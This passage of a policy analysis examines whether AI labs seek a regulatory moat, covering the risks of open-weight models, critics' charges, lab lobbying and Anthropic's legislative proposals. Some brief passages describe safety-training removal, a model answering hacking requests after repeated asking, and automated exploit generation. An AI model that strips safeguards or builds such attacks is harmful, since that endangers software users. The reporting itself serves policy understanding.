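Closed labs would gain most directly. On Raschka's index, the best closed model scored 368 on 3 December. The best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323. Without the Chinese models, the closed model's lead over the best open one would grow from 31 points to 45. If customers valued each point equally, the extra amount they would pay for the closed model would rise by about 45 percent. Competition among the closed labs would probably prevent the leader from charging all of that, but it would do much less to hold down prices if the labs were colluding.

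Limits on open-weight models could deprive startups of an essential input. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, a startup group, said in *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) that a ban would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies". Anysphere, which built its latest coding product on a Moonshot model, competes with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding tools, and without open models it might have to buy from them. Vipra and Korinek warned in 2023 that leading developers could in this way extend their power into the products built on their models.

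This is why critics distrust the labs' warnings about open weights. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both labs were making such warnings in Washington, and that David Sacks thought extra scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture. Twenty-five companies and groups signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July, a letter urging the government not to restrict open models. None of them sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. OpenAI and Google signed a few days later, but Anthropic did not.

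Amodei replied on 27 July in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never supported a ban on open models and that harmless ones were a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop terrorists or foreign armies. He conceded that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote, "that has never been my goal". He wants to keep advanced chips from China, crack down on large-scale distillation, and test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

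Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, objected that the measures would take away what makes open models useful. The objection has some force. By Amodei's own account, chip controls and action against distillation would hold back Chinese developers, who make most of the leading open models. The two measures could therefore weaken competition in the United States even without a law against open weights. But Amodei supports them mainly to limit military and police use of AI by authoritarian governments, a danger that would exist even if no Chinese lab published a model.

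According to Parekh (2026, *AI*), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been on the other side of the argument over China and open models all year. He told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that open models were "important to America's freedom to innovate" and helped researchers examine AI's safety (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Huang and Amodei both oppose a ban, but the July letter claims that openness helps people develop safeguards, while Amodei thinks broad access may help attackers more than defenders.

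Nvidia also has money at stake. It sells the chips that run AI models, so each of the thousands of businesses that can run a free model is a potential customer. If a few closed labs served everyone, Nvidia would depend on a few powerful buyers, and Google already designs its own chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*, connects Huang's support for open weights with the continued relevance of CUDA, the software programmers use to run their work on Nvidia's chips. Huang's arguments about competition may still be right, but they warrant the same skepticism about self-interest as Anthropic's arguments about danger.

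### How much danger does open release add?

The safety case for limits starts from the fact that nobody can undo a release. AISI describes the risk from releasing a dangerous model as "persistent and irreversible", although it values open models and uses them in its own safety research.

Safeguards on open models are also weak. The House chairmen say that someone could strip them from Z.ai's newest model with a few thousand dollars of computing. Open models often have few safeguards to remove. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but answered after a few repeated requests.

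The risk a release adds depends on what attackers could already do without it. They may be able to use older open models, get around a closed lab's safeguards or hire a skilled hacker. If an open model is no more useful to attackers than these options, restricting it makes nobody much safer. Capability scores measure a model's potential for harm but not how much risk its release adds.

Open-weight models have considerable potential for use in hacking. AISI found that the two open models it tested in mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months in 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for Z.ai's later GLM-5.3. In an October study on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a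 cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. An attacker could do this on private machines, where no lab would see it or close the account.

There is less evidence of actual harm. The House chairmen cite public reports that an attacker who broke into several South Korean banks in the autumn used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This shows that criminals use open models, but not that the attacks would have failed without one. No study has counted how many attacks open weights made possible. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so real companies may be harder to break into.

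The first open model with a dangerous new ability may add a lot of risk, but the tenth adds very little because attackers already have the other nine. A rule that blocked an American open model no more dangerous than GLM-5.3 would remove a competitor and protect almost nobody. Delaying the first model with a dangerous ability, however, could give defenders time to fix their software. The developer could sell monitored access during the delay and publish the weights afterwards.

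Biology gives a stronger reason for caution than hacking does. AISI's results cover only hacking, so they can't settle the matter. Software companies can often repair a flaw within days, but Amodei points out that developing and distributing defences against a new virus could take years. If an open model gave many people real help with making such a virus, a few months' delay would not be enough.

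### Can open developers reduce the danger?

Open developers can try to make a model less dangerous before releasing it. According to AISI, no current approach guarantees safety, but several could meaningfully reduce the risk, especially when combined.

Developers could filter the training data, for example by removing material about cyberattacks. Someone who wanted to restore the missing skills would have to find suitable material and train the model on it, which is probably harder than removing a model's trained refusals. But filtering may also make the model worse at finding security flaws to repair. Lawmakers could reasonably give developers credit for filtering if tests show that it works, but they shouldn't assume that it will make every model safe.

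### A test for rules on open models

The law firm Mishcon de Reya recommends basing regulation on capability, risk and enforceable controls rather than on openness alone. Three questions can help show whether a rule does this. Is it based on measured risk, including the risk a release adds beyond what attackers already have? Does it apply equally to equally dangerous closed models? Can open developers feasibly comply?

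Amodei's July proposal for mandatory testing does well on the first question. It would cover models capable enough to be dangerous and exempt weaker ones built by startups and universities. To measure added risk, testers would also have to compare each new model with the open models people can already download.

The proposal treats open and closed models equally on paper, but whether it did so in practice would depend on how the testers worked. They should test an open model with its safeguards removed, since users can remove them. They should test a closed model with its safeguards in place, try to get around those safeguards, and assess how easily someone could steal the weights. If they trusted a closed lab's safeguards without checking them, the test would favour that lab.

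The third question is the hardest for Amodei. In his July essay, he says testing should establish whether developers can make open models safe enough, and he mentions promising research on training methods. According to Parekh, by November he preferred letting government block models that reached certain capability levels without matching safeguards. An open developer could comply if filtered data or a delayed release counted as a safeguard. But if the law required monitoring or the power to withdraw the model, it would amount to a ban on open release above that level, whatever Amodei intended. The proposal passes only if the final text accepts safeguards that work after release.

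The House chairmen's proposed limits on Chinese models are a weaker safety rule. They depend on the developer's nationality, so a power station could still use an American model with the same hacking abilities. They would also do nothing about criminals who download GLM-5.3. Moonshot could remove every dangerous ability from its next model and the limits would still apply to it. The chairmen's best reply is that a Chinese model might behave in harmful ways that ordinary tests miss, which matters more in a power station than in a food delivery app. That justifies care in choosing suppliers for sensitive sites, but it doesn't justify keeping the models out of the wider market.

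Customers could comply with the chairmen's limits, though with some difficulty. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, gives American companies a domestic open model about three months behind the leading Chinese one. If the government helped close that gap before imposing the limits, customers would lose much less, and the closed labs would gain much less from their rivals' exclusion.

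## Who says the labs want a regulatory moat, and what would prove it?

The people who accuse the labs of wanting a regulatory moat disagree about most other AI policy questions. Some want no new laws, while others want much stricter laws than the labs have proposed. Many have money or a cause at stake.

### Investors

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation on 14 October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's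 AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Sacks is also a venture capitalist (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*), and startup investors generally benefit when startups face fewer rules.

Sacks left that post in March 2026 but still helps lead a council that advises the president on science, and he has updated the charge several times. In July he said that treating Chinese open models as stolen property would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, and that Anthropic did not want the competition, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). In August he called Amodei's proposed testing regime "a DMV for AI", after the offices that license American drivers, and predicted long queues for approval. In September, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI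 to slow down*, he told the labs to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay when a defective product hurts someone. This last version is the easiest to check, because anyone can read a proposed law to see whether it would protect the maker of an approved model from lawsuits.

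Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had made a similar charge in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He cast some AI chief executives as Yandle's bootleggers, hoping for "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". His firm says it speaks for "little tech", but Masnick (2026) points out that Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, Johnston (2026) reports that the firm has since helped launch a $100 million super PAC, a group that can spend without limit on elections, to promote its views. Johnston wrote for the Midas Project, which campaigns against the firm's influence.

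Self-interest explains Joe Lonsdale's criticism less well. He has invested in Anthropic and would share the profits from any moat. Yet in September 2026 he warned that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI want could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*. But he also co-founded the software company Palantir, which may prefer to have many AI suppliers.

### Researchers who favour open models

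Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main AI research team, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Ng runs a fund that builds AI startups, but in 2024 he joined the board of Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, so he has interests on both sides of the dispute.

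In 2023, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning, also accused the heads of the leading labs of attempting regulatory capture. He renewed the charge in November 2025, after Anthropic reported a cyberattack that relied heavily on AI. When a US senator expressed alarm, LeCun replied, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture", according to Fortune. He said they were using "dubious studies" to get open-source models "regulated out of existence". LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which had released many open models, and he now runs his own AI company.

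The cyberattack was an odd example for LeCun's argument, because the attackers used Anthropic's own closed model. AISI's later tests also weaken the claim that the danger from open models is dubious, since open models are now only a few months behind closed ones at hacking. LeCun could still be right that Anthropic would benefit if lawmakers overreacted.

### Free-market and anti-monopoly critics

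The R Street Institute, citing its analyst Adam Thierer, says AI incumbents often write the rules that bind them, because lawmakers depend on their expertise. R Street, which generally favors markets, would leave much of AI safety to insurers, rating firms and voluntary standards bodies, which would compete to provide trustworthy rules. But incumbents can capture private bodies too, as the steel makers did when they packed the vote on plastic conduit.

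*Against AI regulatory capture*, a 2026 column in The Alpena News, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which airlines came to control and which approved no new trunk carriers (major long-distance airlines) in 40 years. This is a good argument against licences like the Board's, which it could refuse because it thought the public didn't need another airline. In 1978 Congress began removing the Board's control over entry and left safety to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and new airlines soon appeared. Amodei proposed the FAA as a template for AI regulation in June 2026. A regulator that can only check whether an AI model passes published safety tests has much less power to protect incumbents than the Board had, though the tests could still be expensive.

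Anti-monopoly writers want more regulation but don't trust the labs to design it. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, and warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want a new expert agency, and blame Congress for never regulating the markets AI depends on, such as cloud computing and app stores. These writers' stake is political rather than commercial, since they have argued for stronger control of large technology companies in general.

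Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom, but argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests can't be aligned. Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Karpf also objects to Amodei's comparison between bank supervisors and METR, the outside evaluator that Anthropic lets in. Bank supervisors matter because government can impose serious penalties, and METR has no such power. Sacks also distrusts the arrangement, because he doubts that METR is independent.

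### How good are the replies?

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives the fullest defence of the labs' sincerity. Alexander helped write a well-known forecast of AI catastrophe and so is not neutral, but much of the evidence is easy to verify. Amodei debated the dangers of superintelligence at length in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology. In 2017, while at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. A policy adviser he had hired there suggested a coalition of labs to avoid an arms race. The adviser says that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company would win.

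So Amodei did not invent the fear or the idea of cooperation to protect Anthropic, which he co-founded in 2021. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, accept that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic were afraid, but argue that market incentives later took over both companies. The founders also believed they could be trusted with AI more than companies such as Google and Meta. Someone who believes that may sincerely see a rule that favours their own lab as a public service.

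Alexander's second argument is that scientists outside the labs are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 10 percent or higher. Some former employees have also given warnings at their own expense. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. This is strong evidence that the labs did not make up the danger, but weaker support for their proposals. Although 72 percent of the surveyed researchers wanted more priority for safety research, a researcher can want that and still oppose requiring a licence for new models.

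The labs' defenders can also point out that the opponents of regulation have their own interests and enough money for a $100 million super PAC, which doesn't fit the picture of poor startups fighting a powerful lobby. But as with Nvidia, a financial interest doesn't make the opponents' arguments wrong.

The most specific reply came from Amodei in August 2026. He wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies while "advantaging" smaller ones. He cited SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold as evidence, and said Anthropic had objected to the lower threshold in SB 1047. He added that Anthropic wants tougher tests for frontier models than for weaker ones, and a slowdown that applies only to the very best models. He argued that AI concentrates power because it needs so much computing and that good rules can limit that power, whereas Sacks thinks the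 rules would concentrate it further.

Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, defends regulation by pointing to San Francisco, which has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its many food and labour rules. The comparison shows that safety rules and competition can coexist, but a restaurant is cheap to open. Losing one competitor also matters much more in an industry with five firms, as the earlier worked example showed.

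### Three explanations and what they predict

The critics don't always predict the same behaviour. The Washington Examiner accuses Anthropic of trying to "pull the ladder up", citing in part its endorsement of laws that add liability costs, while Sacks accuses the labs of trying to escape liability. If supporting and opposing liability both count as proof of a moat, no position on liability could clear a lab of the charge.

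A fairer test compares three possible motives. A lab may want a moat, sincerely want to reduce the danger, or mostly want less regulation, like many other companies.

| Policy choice | Lab that wants a moat | Sincere lab | Lab that wants less regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | Favours rules that cost entrants more than itself | Accepts duties that fall mainly on itself | Opposes binding duties, especially its own |
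| Licence or disclosure | Prefers a licence | Prefers whichever suits the danger | Opposes both, or accepts disclosure to avoid a licence |
| Small-firm exemptions | Resists any that would help a real rival | Accepts them unless small models are dangerous | Welcomes them and may ask to be included |
| Liability | Opposes it for itself | Accepts it | Opposes it |
| One federal rule | Wants one it helped write | Wants one that is at least as protective | Wants a weak one that overrides state laws |

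Support for a binding law is evidence against the idea that a lab mostly wants less regulation, but how strong that evidence is depends on the alternative to the law. R Street notes that companies sometimes help write rules because they expect costlier ones if they stay out. A lab that supports a disclosure law may want as little regulation as possible if it is trying to stop a stricter bill, but probably doesn't if the likely alternative is no law at all.

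Liability helps to identify a sincere lab, because the other two kinds would both oppose it. But a lab could accept liability in general and still ask for immunity once a regulator has approved its model. From 9 December 2026, Europe's strict liability rules will treat standalone software as a product, so its makers can owe compensation for defects even if they were not careless. Any attempt by the labs to weaken those rules would be useful evidence against their sincerity.

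Exemptions reveal less about a lab's motives than Amodei suggests, because a frontier lab loses almost nothing by sparing a startup with $5 million in revenue. Its attitude to a developer with $400 million in revenue and a model three months behind the best would reveal much more. Anthropic's objection to the lower threshold in SB 1047 does count against the moat explanation, because a higher threshold would have spared more challengers. But Anthropic was much smaller in 2024 and may partly have wanted relief for itself.

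The timing of Anthropic's move from supporting disclosure laws to supporting licensing is consistent with both self-interest and sincere concern about safety. The company supported disclosure laws in 2025. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The New Republic, Anthropic was overtaking OpenAI as the world's most valuable AI company at about that time, and a company in that position would want licensing if it were seeking a moat. But Anthropic's Mythos model had also just shown how good AI had become at hacking, which would give a sincere company a reason to support licensing.

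Amodei's proposal would limit the blocking power to four dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and protect developers against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A lab that wanted a moat would probably prefer vaguer standards. But he also supports a body like FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers, and large members might gain influence over its rules.

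A rule proposed by Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) would offer another test. It would forbid leading labs from discriminating unjustly in price, speed or quality against startups that build on their models and compete with their applications. A lab that supported the rule would be giving up a way to weaken its rivals. Opposing it would be weaker evidence, since a sincere lab might fear having to serve a customer it considered dangerous.

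### Evidence that fits every explanation

Warnings of catastrophe are weak evidence about a lab's motives. A lab would give them if it were sincere or if it wanted a moat, and even a lab that disliked regulation might like how powerful they make its products sound. A general call for one federal law also fits all three explanations, because one law is cheaper to follow than fifty state laws. Opposition to a particular bill proves little unless the lab explains what it would accept instead.

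A commitment that could cost a lab money can be better evidence of its motives than a dozen essays, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to want a moat, to be sincere, or to want less regulation. The lab then supports an exemption for tiny startups, which a lab that wants a moat would do 60 percent of the time, a sincere lab 80 percent and a lab that wants less regulation 30 percent. The chance that the lab is sincere rises from 33 percent to only 47 percent. If the lab instead supports full liability for itself, and the corresponding figures are 5, 50 and 2 percent, the chance rises to 88 percent.

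A company's public support for regulation can also differ from its private lobbying. The New Republic compares the labs to oil companies, several of which declared support for a global climate agreement before the 2015 Paris talks. Many backed a worldwide carbon tax that nobody had a practical way to introduce, while continuing to lobby against laws they disliked. The article concedes that AI executives, unlike oil executives, have warned loudly about their own products, and that Amodei may believe what he says.

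The best evidence that a lab wants a regulatory moat would be the changes it requested to a bill, especially in private. American lobbying reports are less informative because they list the subjects a company raised and how much it spent, but usually not which side it took. A company can also praise a bill while a trade group it funds tries to defeat it. Aims may differ between labs and from bill to bill, so OpenAI's lobbying can't establish what Anthropic wants.

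## What have the labs lobbied for, and does it fit the accusation?

Most of the labs' lobbying does not fit the accusation. OpenAI, Google and Meta have put far more effort into resisting binding rules than into asking for them, which suggests that they want less regulation rather than protection from competitors. Anthropic has backed binding rules since 2025, nearly all of them aimed at companies of about its own size. That fits sincere concern fairly well, but its latest proposals come close to a licensing requirement, which a lab trying to keep out competitors would also want.

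### OpenAI asked for a licence, then changed its mind

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI development "above a certain scale of capabilities" and to withdraw the licence of any company that broke its safety standards. He also said that new rules should not hold back small companies, open-source developers or researchers working at a smaller scale. Critics have cited this testimony ever since as proof that OpenAI wanted protection from competitors. OpenAI was the clear leader at the time, and exempting these smaller developers would have done little to weaken its position.

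A month later, TIME reported that OpenAI had been privately lobbying to soften the EU's AI Act, citing documents obtained from the European Commission. A company that wanted a licensing system would presumably have kept asking for one. In a September 2022 paper to the Commission, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, then its best-known model, was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. Earlier drafts of the Act had suggested treating all general-purpose systems as high-risk. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 dropped that idea and gave the makers of such models a shorter list of duties.

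OpenAI was not solely responsible for this, because Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing. They argued that the strictest duties should fall on a company that applies a model to a sensitive task, such as screening job applicants, and not on the company that built the model. This was an attempt to avoid regulation, and it would have moved costs from some of the world's largest firms to their customers, many of them small. But it would not have kept out rivals, since new model developers would have escaped the same duties.

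By May 2025 Altman had reversed his position on licensing, telling another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to make companies get government approval before releasing powerful AI. OpenAI still had the most popular chatbot in the world, so a licensing requirement might have protected it as much as it would have in 2023. But by then the Trump administration was in office and disliked AI regulation. OpenAI may simply have adjusted its position to suit its audience in either year.

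### The letters on SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, forced the labs to take a position on a specific bill. OpenAI opposed it that August, arguing that it would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state and that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, replied that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it." Google and Meta also wrote to the bill's sponsor with concerns, which in Meta's case included the effect on open models.

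In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if the legislature made large changes. It wanted to remove most of the state's power to act before a catastrophe, drop a proposed new regulator, and rely mainly on liability for companies whose poor safety plans led to disaster. After the legislature adopted some of these changes, Amodei told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he said he was not certain.

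In the same July letter, Anthropic asked the legislature to delete a section requiring uniform, published prices for AI models and large computing clusters. That section resembled the ban on unjust discrimination that Ramzanali and Wheeler later proposed as a protection for startups. The request is therefore one of the few in Anthropic's record to oppose a rule that might have directly helped smaller rivals. But the section had little to do with catastrophic risk, so a lab that cared only about safety might also have wanted it removed.

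Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building a frontier model, said that California should "probably" pass SB 1047. He had warned about AI for years, and the bill would have covered xAI's largest models. But xAI trailed OpenAI, and might have welcomed a law that slowed OpenAI down if xAI itself could afford to comply.

The lobbying over SB 1047 fits poorly with the claim that labs support safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and it would have been hard on open-weight developers. That was about as good a bill as a closed lab seeking protection could expect, yet OpenAI and Google argued against it. Anthropic, the closed lab that came to favor the bill, first tried to weaken it.

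### The transparency laws

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's milder replacement for SB 1047, in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. When Anthropic later announced how it would comply, it said the law formalises practices that "responsible labs already voluntarily follow". Critics can cite this as clear evidence that the law would require little change from Anthropic. Anthropic adds that the law stops labs from quietly abandoning those practices as models improve or competition increases. A company that wanted to remain free to drop them would not welcome such a law, even if complying required little change at first.

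In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models or a safety agreement with the federal government. OpenAI already had a federal agreement, and a newcomer might not have been able to get one, so the proposal could have favoured established labs. The advantage would have been small, though, because SB 53's heavier duties fall on so few companies. Meta lobbied against the bill, then called it a positive step after Newsom signed it.

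The labs split again over the EU's code in the summer of 2025. Signing is voluntary but gives a company a simpler way to show that it obeys the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, saying that other parts would harm innovation, and Meta refused to sign.

In New York, the labs became more supportive of the RAISE Act as it got closer to becoming law. In June 2025 Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, complained that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. By the end of the year both Anthropic and OpenAI were speaking well of the version that Governor Hochul signed. An analysis from Fudan University quotes Amodei's later statement that Anthropic helped to pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill, SB 315. The analysis interprets the statement partly as a message to investors that Anthropic was ahead of its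 rivals in complying. If so, Anthropic was advertising an advantage over other large companies, because these laws require little or nothing of small ones.

The two companies differ more sharply on liability. WIRED reported in April 2026 that OpenAI was supporting another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would shield frontier developers from liability for disasters such as mass deaths if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. The bill defined a frontier model as one that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have given the largest developers a protection that smaller ones lacked. OpenAI's support for it is probably the position in the company's record that best fits David Sacks's accusation that the labs were trying to escape product liability. Google had made a related request to the White House in 2025,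 arguing that a developer should not be held responsible for other people's misuse of its model.

### The campaign to override state laws

Because Congress has not passed a general AI law, state laws such as SB 53 are the main binding rules on frontier labs in the United States. Congress could pass a federal law that overrides them, which is called preemption.

In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years, without replacing the state rules with a federal safety law. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists working for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were urging the Senate to agree. OpenAI had already asked the White House to exempt companies from state rules if they voluntarily worked with the federal government. Amodei argued against the ban in the New York Times. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

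A company seeking protection from competitors would have had little reason to support that ban. It would have freed a startup from state regulation as much as Google, and perhaps helped the startup more, since it has fewer lawyers to track fifty legislatures. The large companies' support for the ban is therefore among the best evidence that they mainly wanted less regulation.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes continued federal efforts to set a national AI policy, through an executive order in December 2025 and recommendations to Congress in March 2026, while states kept passing their own laws. In June 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for federal regulation that included both duties for developers and preemption. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had specified preemption "far more fully" than the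 methods for measuring danger, the thresholds, or the bodies that would assess models. If Congress adopted such a plan as written, state rules could disappear before anyone had worked out how to apply the federal ones. OpenAI could disprove the suspicion that it wants this gap by proposing that preemption start only once the federal tests are running.

### What Anthropic asked for in June

Anthropic published its proposal eight days after OpenAI's, together with Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The framework (Anthropic, 2026) covers developers that train models using more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

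The spending test matters most for the moat argument because it determines whether the framework covers a close challenger. California's SB 53 would spare a developer with $400 million in revenue the heavier duties, but Anthropic's framework would cover it if it spent more than $1 billion on research, as a company close to the frontier might well do. A cheaper rival such as Z.ai, whose revenue is well under the limit, would be exempt unless it spent that much on research. A lab drafting rules to get rid of low-cost open models would probably not have left that gap, though Anthropic does suggest adding a capability threshold later, which could close it.

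Covered developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would publish a safety framework and a risk report every six months. Within six months of the law's passage, they would also have to hire an outside evaluator with no financial interest in them. Fines would rise with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue, so the largest labs would face the largest penalties.

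Anthropic leaves open how government should stop a dangerous model. Its options include fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects a violation, and in extreme cases limits on models already in use. It also lists ways to restrain the regulator, such as requiring it to go to court or allowing it to act only on specified violations and never on its own assessment of risk. Such limits would protect newcomers from a regulator that favoured incumbents, and Anthropic from one that was stricter than it liked.

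Under the framework, complying with a federal law would not give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption in its favour. That contradicts Sacks's charge about liability, at least with regard to Anthropic's public position. But the framework also proposes channels through which covered developers would report distillation attacks to the government and to one another. This would give official approval to the cooperation against copying that the labs began in the Frontier Model Forum, and developers below the thresholds would not receive the reports. The measure has a security purpose, but it would also protect the labs' revenue.

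### The October draft and the November essay

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft shows what a lab asked for when it did not expect the public to read it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates complained that the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

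Six weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei published a second essay on pacing AI, which set out five principles for legislation. The essay is stronger than the draft on all three subjects where the two can be compared.

| | June framework | October draft | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Government should explore licensing them | Need no licence | Government, or third parties it licenses, would test models |
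| Power to block a model | Several options, from fines to bans | Only if government shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Covers releases, internal use and training runs |
| State laws | Overridden narrowly, and only by an equally strong federal law | Some overridden | Mostly left free to go further than federal law |

The October draft is awkward for Anthropic, but it does not support the usual accusation. A lab that wanted to keep out competitors would have asked for a powerful licensing agency, whereas the draft would have made the agency prove an imminent catastrophe in court. Evaluators that need no licence should also be easier to find and cheaper to hire, which helps newcomers. It seems more likely that Anthropic wanted less regulation than it had requested in public.

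The draft might also have been a compromise. In October Republicans controlled Congress and the president opposed regulating AI, so a lab that sincerely wanted a law might have drafted the strongest one it thought could pass. In November the Democrats won both houses, and Amodei then asked for more. The timing fits a compromise, but it also fits an attempt to repair the company's reputation after a leak. Anthropic's comments on the next bill in Congress would help show which explanation is right, if they became public.

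### A speed limit for AI that builds AI

The newest idea in Amodei's November essay is a waiting period. After developing a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. An agency could extend the wait. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

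Suppose a new model lets a lab do research one and a half times as fast as before. Over a 90-day wait, the lab does 90 days' worth of work at the old speed instead of 135, so it loses 45 days of progress by that measure. Whether its rivals are also delayed depends on what "significantly greater" means. If the law compares a new model with the best one already in use anywhere, only the leader has to wait, and its rivals catch up. If the law compares it with the developer's own previous model, every lab waits and the leader keeps its position. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei's wording in full, and it does not specify which comparison he intends.

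Anthropic has also begun to act on the proposal alone, as sceptics had challenged the labs to do. Parekh reports that it adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the 14-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over that research. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the lab's research continues in the meantime. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, but they suggest that Anthropic is making a real but small sacrifice.

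Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic had gone public by then, and Parekh notes that its share price rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement. Henderson also used share prices to test whether coal companies gained from safety laws. The evidence here is much weaker, because one morning's trading in one company isn't enough to separate the essay's effect from other influences on the price.

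*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. According to Axios, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". Lifland thought the plan did not go nearly far enough. He supports the testing rules and likes the waiting period but wants a longer one. He would rather cap the computing power that labs use for AI research, and he favours pausing that research as soon as possible. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) strongly agreed with Amodei that states should stay free to regulate and that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

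Under a part of the five principles that got less attention, government could stop a lab from training a model too capable for its safeguards, even without an imminent danger. Parekh, in his summary, calls this "something close to a license to train". Amodei had never gone so far before. In 2024 his company wanted California to give up most of its power to act before a disaster, but by late 2026 he wanted government to have that power over models that do not exist yet. Amodei attributes the change to the speed of recent progress.

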